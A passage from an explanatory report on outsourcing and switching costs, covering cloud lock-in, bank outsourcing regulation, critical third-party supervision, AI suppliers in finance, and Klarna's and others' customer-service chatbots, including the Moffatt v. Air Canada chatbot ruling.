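A hospital that disliked its overnight radiology service could send the next night's scans to another one, but a bank that runs its payments on one company's cloud may need years to move them. Banks provide some of the best evidence on how hard it is to leave a supplier, because regulators require them to list their outsourcing contracts and to assess how easily they could replace each supplier.

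### What it costs to leave

*Switching cost* means everything a customer must spend or lose to change supplier or take the work back. In the computing contracts of the 1990s, the people who knew the client's systems usually worked for the supplier the client wanted to leave. They had often changed those systems for years without documenting the changes. Some suppliers ran the work on their own software, which a replacement had no right to use. Many contracts also set a fee for leaving early, so that the supplier could recover its upfront spending.

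A cloud provider rents out processing power, storage and software in its own data centres, which customers use over the internet. The customer's staff stay where they are, and many customers can cancel at short notice. But the large providers also sell services that nobody else offers, such as Amazon's database service, DynamoDB. Using it saves programmers a lot of work, but their programs won't run on Microsoft's or Google's cloud until somebody rewrites parts of them. Engineers who have spent years with one provider's tools need retraining to use another's. Providers have also charged customers for moving data out, while usually letting them bring it in for free.

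Rewriting a company's programs for another cloud can cost far more than the transfer charges that customers often complain about. Suppose a company keeps a million gigabytes in one cloud. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving the data out costs $50,000. If 40 engineers on $150,000 a year need two years to rewrite the programs, they cost $12 million. Transfer charges matter more to a company that wants to use two clouds at once. Copying 100,000 gigabytes a day between them would cost about $1.8 million a year at the same rate, which is a good reason not to keep a second provider ready.

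### What a locked-in customer pays

Suppose the same company pays its provider $10 million a year and expects to need the service for five more years. Leaving would cost $12 million, ignoring the transfer charge. Spread over five years without discounting, that is $2.4 million a year, so the provider can charge up to that much more than a competitor before the company gains by leaving. If the competitor charges $7.6 million a year, five years of its service would cost $38 million and the move $12 million, for a total of $50 million, the same as staying.

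Discounting makes the customer's position worse, because the customer pays for the move at the start and saves money only later. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the company would need to save about $3 million a year to justify moving. The provider also benefits when the company has less time to recover the cost of leaving. If the company plans to close the system in two years, the provider can overcharge by $6 million a year. The British tax authority, HMRC, faced a similar calculation when it left its Aspire contract. It would have needed three and a half years of its expected savings to recover the full amount it had set aside.

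A provider won't always charge this much. It may not know what leaving would cost the customer, and overcharging existing customers can put off new ones. Providers may also compete hard for customers before locking them in. A provider that expects to overcharge a customer by $12 million later can offer most of that as a discount at the start. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer called this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". A customer that sees it coming may pay a fair price overall, but only if it can predict what it will need and what leaving will cost. A company that no longer employs people who understand its systems can't predict either very well, and may have to rely on the provider's estimate of how hard it would be to leave.

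### Laws that make leaving cheaper

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice. It must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge only what the switch costs it, and after that it can't charge at all. Providers of basic computing power and storage must also help customers get similar results on the new service, while other providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a usable format.

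In the example above, abolishing the transfer charge saves the company $50,000, or $10,000 a year over five years. The company must still pay the $12 million for engineers, because the Data Act doesn't make the old provider rewrite its customer's programs. The rules on open interfaces could eventually reduce that cost, but they will help less if a customer depends on a service that nobody else sells. A fixed-term contract can still include a penalty for ending it early. After January 2027, providers can still charge companies that use two clouds at once for transfers, but no more than the transfers cost the provider.

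An inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported on 31 July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. The low switching rate could mean that customers were locked in or that they were satisfied, so the group also based its case on the transfer charges, the technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's practice of charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on a competitor's cloud.

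The inquiry group made recommendations rather than ordering either company to change anything. It recommended that the CMA use its powers under a 2024 law on digital markets to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status" in cloud services, and suggested making this a priority early in 2026. The CMA can set specific rules of conduct for a company with that status. Cloud providers dropped some charges without an order. In 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging customers for moving their data out when they left completely. In September 2025 Google also stopped charging customers in the EU and Britain for transfers between clouds they were using together.

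### What regulators require of banks

Financial regulators worry that if a bank can't replace a failed supplier, people may be unable to pay their bills. This is a different concern from overpaying for cloud services, which reduces the bank's profit.

Britain's standard is SS2/21, a 2021 statement on outsourcing from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It took effect in March 2022. Under it, a bank stays responsible for the work it outsources, as a drug company does for a trial that a contractor runs, and keeps a register of its outsourcing contracts. For important services, the contract must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving. The PRA expects the plan to cover both an orderly departure and a "stressed exit", such as when the supplier goes bankrupt,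 and expects banks to test their plans as far as they can.

A small bank is unlikely to be able to inspect Amazon's data centres alone, so the PRA lets banks audit suppliers together or, in some cases, rely on independent certificates. The certificates can confirm that a supplier follows its own security procedures, but they have the same limits as HMRC's performance measures under Aspire.

American regulators take a similar approach. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' dealings with other companies. It covers planning, choosing a supplier, negotiating and monitoring the contract, and ending the relationship. The guidance does not have the force of law, and it leaves banks to decide how much attention each supplier needs.

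The EU made its requirements binding through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology services bought by banks, insurers and other financial firms. Firms' contracts must include rights to audit the supplier, end the agreement and get their data back, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier may also have to take part in simulated cyberattacks. Firms must keep a register of all these contracts, including those for non-critical services.

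Other services come under separate guidelines, which the European Banking Authority revised in September 2026. These cover any outside service that supports a bank's work on a continuing basis, even if the bank would never have done that work itself, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026). As of late November, the authority had not set a date for them to take effect. They keep a 2019 requirement that banks must not become "empty shells", according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*. In effect, this forbids banks from becoming what BusinessWeek called hollow corporations and requires them to keep a retained organization. Regulators can see fairly easily whether a bank has one, but it is harder to see whether its staff still know enough to challenge a supplier, as the National Audit Office's changing verdicts on HMRC showed.

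### Whether banks could really leave

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects their outsourcing registers every year. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82 percent of the critical functions these banks had outsourced to external suppliers at the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Of those, 95 percent were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so the banks had no easy alternative to their current supplier for about 78 percent of the critical functions they had outsourced externally.

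These percentages appear to be shares of spending, so a large contract counts for more than a small one. Morgan Lewis' *Outsourcing and its risks are a top priority* (2024) reports an earlier ECB analysis in which banks considered only 5 percent of critical external contracts, by number, impossible to move to another supplier. The figure for the end of 2022 was 12.5 percent by spending, so the contracts that banks considered impossible to move were apparently larger than average.

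The banks also did the rating. They rated 73.7 percent of the contracts difficult to move and 8.6 percent impossible, which together make up the 82 percent, according to slides from the ECB (2025). The share rated impossible had fallen by about 4 points in a year, while the share rated difficult had risen by 6. A bank might use "difficult" for a six-month project or a five-year one. It might also choose "difficult" because calling a contract easy to replace would invite the ECB to ask for proof.

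A bank can't have a credible exit plan for contracts that it can neither move nor take back, which made up about 3 percent of the spending. For the rest, much depends on how long the bank has to leave. HMRC had to leave some services with its suppliers three years longer than it had planned, even though the suppliers were still in business and running its systems. A bank could probably leave too if it had several years and a cooperative supplier, but it could not if the supplier collapsed next month.

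Exit plans might also fail if many banks need to use them at once. No bank can see this problem by looking only at its own plan, which could still pass an inspection. Half of the spending on critical external contracts goes to only 30 suppliers. Suppose 20 banks use the same cloud provider, and each has a sensible plan to move to one of its two competitors with the help of 40 experienced engineers. If one bank leaves, it can probably hire them. If the provider fails, the 20 banks together need 800 such engineers at once, and the two competitors need enough spare machines for every bank.

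Banks can test some of this, but the tests are narrower than a real exit. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that the time a practice switch takes is not the time a real exit needs, because a drill can leave out negotiating a contract and setting up the new supplier. The paper also describes tests of software that passes requests from AI agents to outside services, using scripted requests and simulated suppliers. When a supplier had carried out a request but its reply was lost, software that tried the next supplier repeated the action every time. A bank that handled payments this way could pay the same bill twice. A more cautious version stopped and checked with the first supplier, so it avoided the duplicate but could not finish the request immediately.

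The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029, published on 19 November 2026, include a review of banks' dependence on cloud providers. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the review will examine both whether a bank's contract is in order and what the bank can do if a service becomes unavailable.

### The Amazon outage

On 20 October 2025 an error in an automated system deleted the internet address of the DynamoDB database service at Amazon's northern Virginia data centres, so programs could no longer find it. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but many other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB took most of the day to recover fully. In Britain, the outage disrupted online services at organizations including Lloyds Bank, Halifax and HMRC. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* says that the outage affected many financial firms and showed how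 far the sector depended on a few suppliers.

A plan to move to another provider over two years doesn't help a bank during a fifteen-hour outage, when it needs a second system that is already running. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions depended on the Virginia region, so even a bank that kept its systems in London could have trouble. Form3, a British company that processes payments for banks, runs its service on several clouds at once so payments can continue if one fails. This protects its customers from a failure at Amazon but makes them dependent on Form3.

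As with GVK Biosciences, the laboratory that many drug companies shared, the customers all lost the service together. Banks may still have reason to outsource, since a large provider may well run its computers more reliably than most banks would. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent started with a failure at an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures don't show whether outsourced systems failed more often than in-house ones, because we don't know how much of the firms' computing was outsourced.

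The direct losses have also been fairly small. In one ECB survey, banks reported losing €148 million because outsourced services were unavailable or poor, according to FStech's *Euro zone banks losing millions due to poor IT outsourcing, ECB finds*. That was 360 percent more than in 2021, but a few large events accounted for it. Regulators worry more about a rare failure that stops many banks at once, and it is hard to judge how bad that would be from the losses in an ordinary year.

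### Supervising the suppliers

A single bank has little reason to pay to protect other banks, and it cannot make Amazon reorganize its data centres. The EU and Britain have therefore begun to supervise some suppliers directly. Britain calls a supplier a *critical third party* if so many financial firms depend on it that a failure could threaten the financial system.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they used the registers that firms keep under DORA to identify the most important suppliers, then considered what each one did and how hard it would be to replace. The 19 companies they chose include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as older outsourcing companies such as IBM, which ran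 Kodak's data centres, and Kyndryl, which IBM later created to take over much of its work running customers' systems. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* explains that supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations and require plans for fixing problems.

Even so, the supervisors' strongest measure is indirect. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Banks could obey without serious disruption only if they could switch to an alternative. The supervisors therefore have the least power over the suppliers that are hardest to replace, which are the ones they most need to supervise.

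The list also leaves out companies further down the chain. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for millions of websites, was not on it, and a fault there took many of those sites offline on the day the list appeared. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors could reach such companies by examining how the listed suppliers choose their subcontractors. This would be a large job, since the ECB found that banks' outsourcing contracts had four subcontractors on average.

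Britain moved later. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could increase the risks to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created powers in 2023 to designate such suppliers as critical third parties. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle serve British customers. On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added five more, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). One was Form3, which supports the point that its customers had gained a new dependence. The others were BlackRock, which sells investment management software as well as managing money, the data company Bloomberg, and two financial technology suppliers, Bottomline and Broadridge.

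The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, supervise these companies together. Their requirements can include tests of how the supplier would handle a serious disruption, reports to regulators and customers after an incident, and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators look only at services that matter to the whole financial sector and do not check whether a particular bank has chosen its supplier well or can leave it, so the bank keeps all its existing duties, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear.

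### AI models as outsourced services

A bank that uses a developer's AI model over the internet is buying a computing service, and regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to it. The FCA holds that a firm cannot outsource its responsibility to an algorithm, a technology supplier or a language model, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). In October 2026 the FCA also told firms to keep fallback options and to understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. In July 2026 the EU authorities issued a statement on the most advanced AI models, mainly about the technology and cyber risks they create. The statement is addressed to financial firms and places no new legal duties on AI developers, but it will still affect developers because firms have to write DORA's requirements into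 their contracts.

British firms already depend on outside suppliers for much of their AI. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems and 53 percent of the most important ones. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54 percent of reported supplier relationships, compared with 44 percent in the 2024 survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The increase is uncertain because the regulators changed the questions and the firms they asked, and most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had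 tested an exit plan.

AI suppliers can also change a service while the customer is using it. In February 2026 members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and other experts that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also record a concern that computing capacity and expertise are so concentrated that firms might struggle to respond if a widely used AI service failed. Twenty banks trying to leave one cloud at the same time would face the same difficulty. A firm that moves to another model may also have to rewrite its instructions and test the results again.

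Neither the EU's 2025 list nor the British list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in April that regulators could treat an AI supplier as critical if its failure would threaten financial stability (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She added that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole system, though the risks could grow quickly. After the cloud designations in July, the Committee said that the government might need to add specific AI firms later, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties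 Regime*.

Google develops AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' models through their clouds, so a bank may get its AI from a supplier that regulators already supervise. But according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, that supervision covers only services that matter to the whole financial sector. The list includes Google's cloud business, but that doesn't by itself mean that anyone is supervising Google's AI models.

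Breeden's caution is consistent with the 2026 survey. Of the firms that answered in full, 80 percent were using AI agents, but mostly to advise people who made the decisions, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. If an advisory system stops working, staff can still make the decisions as long as they remember how. The argument for waiting becomes weaker as firms let agents act on their own. Britain made its first designations five years after its 2021 warning about cloud providers, and financial firms could become much more dependent on AI developers in less time.

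## AI agents in place of outsourced customer service

In the 2026 survey of British financial firms, AI agents mostly advised staff, who still made the decisions. A customer service chatbot often has more independence, because it can settle a question without an employee reading the conversation. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, has published more figures about its chatbot than most companies have about theirs. In February 2024 it claimed that an assistant built with OpenAI was already doing the work of 700 people.

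For decades, companies have paid outside call centres to answer their customers, and scripted calls have been among the easiest work to send abroad. A company that installs a chatbot is therefore often replacing a supplier's staff. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company employed no customer service agents and bought the service from several large providers. He said Klarna had needed about 3,000 of their agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000.

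General Motors and the British tax authority handed over work that their own employees understood. Klarna had already stopped answering customers itself, so it had little first-hand experience of the job to lose when it introduced the assistant. The change may have given Klarna more control, since its own engineers worked on the assistant, though the company now depended on OpenAI for the underlying model.

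### What the assistant did

In an announcement reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. These are Klarna's own figures, and OpenAI, which sold Klarna the technology, used several of them in its marketing.

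The assistant handled two thirds of the chats but did the work of only 700 agents, or 23 percent of the 3,000 that Klarna normally needed. If all 3,000 had only answered chats, the chats left to human agents would have taken between six and seven times as long, on average, as the ones the assistant took over. Some agents probably answered phones or emails too, which would make the gap smaller. Either way, the assistant was mostly dealing with short, simple questions, such as whether a payment had gone through.

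The number of agents the assistant replaced is also hard to interpret. In the first month, 2.3 million conversations counted as the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 each. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, equal to the work of about 800 people, or 1,600 each. One errand might take several conversations, and the assistant had learned to answer harder questions, such as why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service. Either could plausibly explain the lower number per person, so the rise from 700 to 800 is not a simple measure of growth.

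A chatbot can match human agents' average satisfaction score while giving customers worse service. Suppose human agents satisfy 90 percent of customers with simple questions and 60 percent of those with hard ones, and two thirds of the questions are simple. Their average is 80 percent. A chatbot that takes only the simple questions and satisfies 80 percent of those customers matches that average, though human agents satisfied 90 percent on the same questions. The human agents then have only hard questions left, so their average drops to 60 percent and the chatbot appears better. A fair test would compare human agents and the chatbot on the same kind of question, and Klarna's headline figures don't provide that comparison.

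Repeat inquiries are a better measure, because customers often write again if nobody has solved their problem, though some give up. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the software engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". It repeated Klarna's help pages accurately, invented nothing, and quickly passed him to a person. He described it as a filter in front of customer support. Such a filter is useful if it answers the easy questions, but a count of its conversations may also include customers who had to go through it to reach a person.

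The evidence that AI can help human agents is stronger. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and inexperienced agents improved most. Klarna had used a tool of this kind before it let its new assistant talk to customers by itself, but the study is not evidence of how well the new assistant worked.

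Klarna estimated that the assistant would improve its profit by $40 million in 2024, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. Siemiatkowski explained that this was the difference between what Klarna had expected to pay its customer service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. He did not mention the cost of building and running the assistant, which Klarna would have to subtract from that saving. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and put the saving at about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

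### The report that Klarna dismissed 700 people

Many articles say that Klarna replaced 700 of its employees with AI. Chum (2026) was still making the claim in August 2026, in the Polish headline *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers").

The most likely explanation is that journalists combined two events. Klarna laid people off in 2022, after investors became less willing to fund companies like it. TechRadar put the number at 700 and stated in a 2024 headline that the layoffs were unrelated to the assistant. Siemiatkowski put it at around 800 and told CBS News that none of those laid off had worked in customer service. He also said that launching the assistant would not lead to layoffs at Klarna in the short term.

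Siemiatkowski had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with Klarna's use of outside suppliers for customer service. If it had no customer service employees of its own, it could not dismiss 700 of them. Its suppliers suddenly had less work from a large customer, and they may have moved the agents to other accounts, left vacancies unfilled or laid people off. Klarna's statements don't show which. The number usually becomes public when a company cuts its own staff, but job losses at a call centre may never be reported under the name of the client that bought less.

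Klarna's own workforce also shrank, mainly for other reasons. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that it fell from about 7,000 people in 2022 to 3,000 in early 2026. Some of the fall came from layoffs in 2022, and much of the rest from a hiring freeze that began in 2023. The freeze covered most jobs outside engineering, so Klarna did not replace most of the people who left. Siemiatkowski attributes much of the reduction to AI, but these employees were not the people whose chats the assistant took over.

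### What Klarna changed in 2025

In an interview Bloomberg published on 8 May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna would invest in human support, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Newspapers and websites reported that Klarna had given up on replacing people with AI.

Klarna had not reduced the assistant's role. A spokeswoman told CX Dive that it still handled two thirds of inquiries, as it had at the start. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong and that the assistant was taking on more work, although he admitted that he often predicts things will happen in three months when they will probably take three years. In June he predicted that AI would take so many white-collar jobs that it could cause a recession, according to *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven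 job displacement will cause a recession* (Hogg, 2025).

Klarna was testing what he called an "Uber-type" arrangement, in which people in Sweden would log in from home and choose their own hours. It had two such workers when he announced the plan, and pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he hoped these workers would eventually replace Klarna's outsourced human support, a few thousand agents at its suppliers.

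His remark about quality therefore probably applied at least as much to cheap call centres as to the chatbot. He did not say that the assistant gave bad answers, and his remedy was to find better people for the conversations it couldn't handle. Klarna wanted to recruit students, professionals, entrepreneurs and even some of its own customers. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* points out that Klarna could use these workers at busy times without rebuilding a large permanent department. Klarna would choose and direct them itself but keep them as freelancers, so this was not insourcing in the way that GM's hiring was.

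There is little public sign that the pilot has come close to replacing thousands of agents. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to fall below 2,000 by 2030 as people left. He expected the lasting jobs to be in managing relationships with retailers such as Nike and Shein. The events of 2025 can reasonably be called a reversal in that Klarna stopped treating human support mainly as a cost to cut, but it did not rehire people it had replaced with AI or take work away from the assistant.

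### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut its own employees' jobs. In July 2025 it announced that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized, and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

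The bank had reason to hesitate even on its own figure, since 2,000 calls a week is only about nine per working day for each of the 45 people. Unless the calls were unusually long, the AI system had not removed 45 people's work. A manager who knew how many calls an employee normally takes could have checked this in a few minutes. The mistake was easy to correct because the employees had barely begun to leave and had a union that could challenge the bank's figures with what its members saw at work. Agents employed by an outside supplier could rarely have challenged Klarna's figures in this way.

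Salesforce, an American business software company, made a much larger cut and apparently did not reverse it. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of these people to other work, such as sales. Salesforce sells the same AI agents to other companies, so announcing the cut also advertised the product, and the company would have had good reason to keep quiet about a drop in quality. The lack of a reversal shows that Salesforce could run customer support with fewer people, but not whether customers got help as good as before.

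At Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's Ikea shops, a chatbot came to handle about 47 percent of customer inquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs, Ingka retrained many of the employees to advise customers on interior design, a business that brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. Some of that revenue would have come in without the retraining. But if the chatbot had performed poorly, Ingka would still have employed people who knew how to answer customers' questions, whereas Salesforce, in the same position, would have had to hire and train many replacements.

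### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

A company that saves money by letting a chatbot talk to customers may have to pay for what the chatbot tells them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about its reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim.

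Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also noted that the correct policy was on another page of its website. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to think one part more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Ivanova gives the refund as $880, which is roughly what he had asked for.

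The decision does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared defence might have changed the outcome, since Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence about how the chatbot worked. Still, the reasoning follows the usual principle that organizations are responsible for work they delegate. The FDA held Aventis responsible for its contractor's monitoring, and British regulators hold banks responsible for work they outsource. Air Canada was asking for more protection from liability than it would normally have had if an employee of an outsourced call centre had given Moffatt the same answer.

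### Surveys of regret and reversal

These cases can't show how often companies change their minds, because journalists are more likely to report a dramatic cut or an embarrassing retreat than a chatbot that works reasonably well. Surveys should help, but most come from companies that sell related products or services.

The IBTimes UK article of July 2026 makes the broadest claim, crediting CNBC with finding that around half of companies that had replaced employees with AI suffered a costly reversal and rehired. The article doesn't give the sample or the wording of the question. It uses Klarna as an example, although Klarna had no customer service employees to rehire.

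In 2025 Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior managers. It found that 39 percent had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55 percent of those, or about 21 percent of everyone surveyed, thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. These figures don't measure rehiring, because a manager could give this answer after dismissing the wrong people, without hiring anyone back.

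Gartner, which sells advice to companies, predicted the same year that half of the organizations expecting large cuts in customer service staff would abandon those plans by 2027. It published the forecast with a survey of 163 customer service managers, 95 percent of whom planned to keep some human agents. Klarna would have belonged to that 95 percent even when it was most enthusiastic about AI. A company that abandons a planned cut hasn't necessarily dismissed or rehired anyone. Because all three claims involve a figure of about half, readers can easily mistake a forecast or a regret for evidence that companies took people back.

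A 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting to make them work, covered AI projects in general. A quarter of the projects had delivered the expected return, and 16 percent had spread across the whole company. Nearly two thirds of the executives agreed that the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. That attitude would help explain hasty cuts, but the survey did not measure them.

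Surveys of customers have the same problem. CX Dive cites a Verint survey in which more than two thirds of customers reported a bad experience with a chatbot, and a Five9 survey in which 86 percent valued empathy and human connection above a quick response. Both companies sell customer service technology. People may also prefer a quick response when they only want to know whether a payment has arrived.

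### What happened to the call-centre companies

If other companies could do what Klarna claimed, call-centre suppliers would lose much of their business. Shares in the largest supplier, the French company Teleperformance, fell sharply in the days after Klarna's announcement. The fall reflected investors' expectations, but the company's sales held up better, with revenue rising from about €8.3 billion in 2023 to €10.3 billion in 2024. Most of the increase came from buying a competitor, Majorel, but revenue grew by 2.6 percent even without such effects. Concentrix, a large American rival, also grew mainly by buying another company.

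Growth of 2.6 percent is slow but not a collapse. Clients may have been waiting for contracts to end, or their chatbots may have answered questions that customers wouldn't have bothered to phone about. One year of sales data isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from an ordinary slowdown in demand.

A supplier's incentive to automate depends partly on how its client pays. Suppose a supplier charges $20 an hour and needs 1,000 hours to answer 5,000 questions. If AI cuts the time to 800 hours, the supplier's revenue falls from $20,000 to $16,000. If it charges $4 per question instead, it still collects $20,000 and keeps what it saves on wages. Suppliers paid by the hour therefore have little reason to automate until a client threatens to do it without them. A supplier paid by the question has good reason to automate, but may also close conversations before it has solved the customer's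 problem. In either case, the client needs to know how difficult the remaining questions are, because a price that was fair when most questions were simple will be too low once a chatbot answers the simple ones.

### Which earlier pattern this resembles

Poor measurement explains these cases better than lost expertise does. Klarna could easily count chats and minutes, and by Siemiatkowski's account it gave cost too much weight. Commonwealth Bank counted the calls its new system took and misjudged how much work was left. HMRC had similar trouble with Aspire, where it was easier to check whether systems were running than whether HMRC was paying for the right ones.

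Both companies could still go back to using people, because Klarna had more than 2,000 outsourced agents and Commonwealth Bank had kept its employees. Some of what happened was also ordinary trial and error. McDonald's tested AI at its drive-throughs for three years and stopped after mistakes that included adding bacon to an ice cream and giving a customer 260 Chicken McNuggets. Testing a change in part of the business and ending the trial if it works badly is a sensible way to manage risk. Klarna was embarrassed largely because it announced its results after one month.

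Klarna's plans for its freelancers suggest that it missed something it had lost through earlier outsourcing. Its spokeswoman said that the freelancers would combine helping customers with "real-time product feedback". A human agent who answers 50 complaints about one shop's refunds may work out what the shop is doing wrong, much as the clinical monitors in Azoulay's study worked out why patients weren't joining a trial. A call centre paid to answer chats has little reason to pass this on. A chatbot can record every complaint, but somebody at Klarna still has to read the records and know the business well enough to understand them.

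## What studies of many firms and contracts found

The nine cases involve very different kinds of work, but the same questions apply to each.

| Case | Function handed over | Knowledge kept | How trouble appeared | Did the work come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | Data centres, networks and support for personal computers | Its own staff still developed new software | Friction with Digital over the network contract | No, but some of it moved to other suppliers |
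| British tax authority | Most of its computing | Too few people who could plan systems or judge prices | Auditors found high prices and ageing technology | Partly, from 2015 |
| General Motors | About 90 percent of its IT | Some 1,500 IT employees, including senior technical managers | A crucial computer failed, and projects started slowly | Yes, from 2012 |
| Boeing's 787 | Design and manufacture of large sections | Probably much of what it needed, though it supervised lightly | Sections arrived late or incomplete, and some didn't fit | Partly, when Boeing bought suppliers' plants |
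| Schwinn | Most of its bicycle production | A brand and a dealer network, but fewer manufacturing skills | Its supplier sold identical bicycles for less | No |
| Aventis's Ketek trial | Monitoring of trial sites | Auditors, a statistician and the power to act | The contractor reported warning signs, and Aventis let the site continue | No, the trial ended first |
| American hospitals' scans | Overnight preliminary readings | Radiologists who read each scan again | Little trouble | The final reading never left |
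| Euro-area banks | Critical computing and other services | Varies from bank to bank | Banks rated most critical contracts hard to leave | Seldom an easy option |
| Klarna | Customer service, to call centres and then partly to AI | Engineers who worked on the assistant, but no service agents | Its chief executive admitted to lower quality | No, though it tried out freelancers |

Clients had the least trouble when their own employees still did a version of the work. Hospital radiologists reread the overnight scans, and Kodak's developers kept writing software for the machines that IBM ran. Clients found it easier to check whether a service was running than whether they had bought the right thing at a fair price. They brought work back in-house most smoothly when the people who understood it were still doing it for another company, as at General Motors.

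The causes of trouble differ more than the phrase "hollow corporation" suggests. Much of the trouble at the tax authority and at two of the jet engine makers came from lost expertise. Aventis, and probably Boeing, employed people who could see the problem but didn't act on what they knew. Schwinn's supplier became its rival. A bank's own experts can do little about a cloud failure that hits every bank at once.

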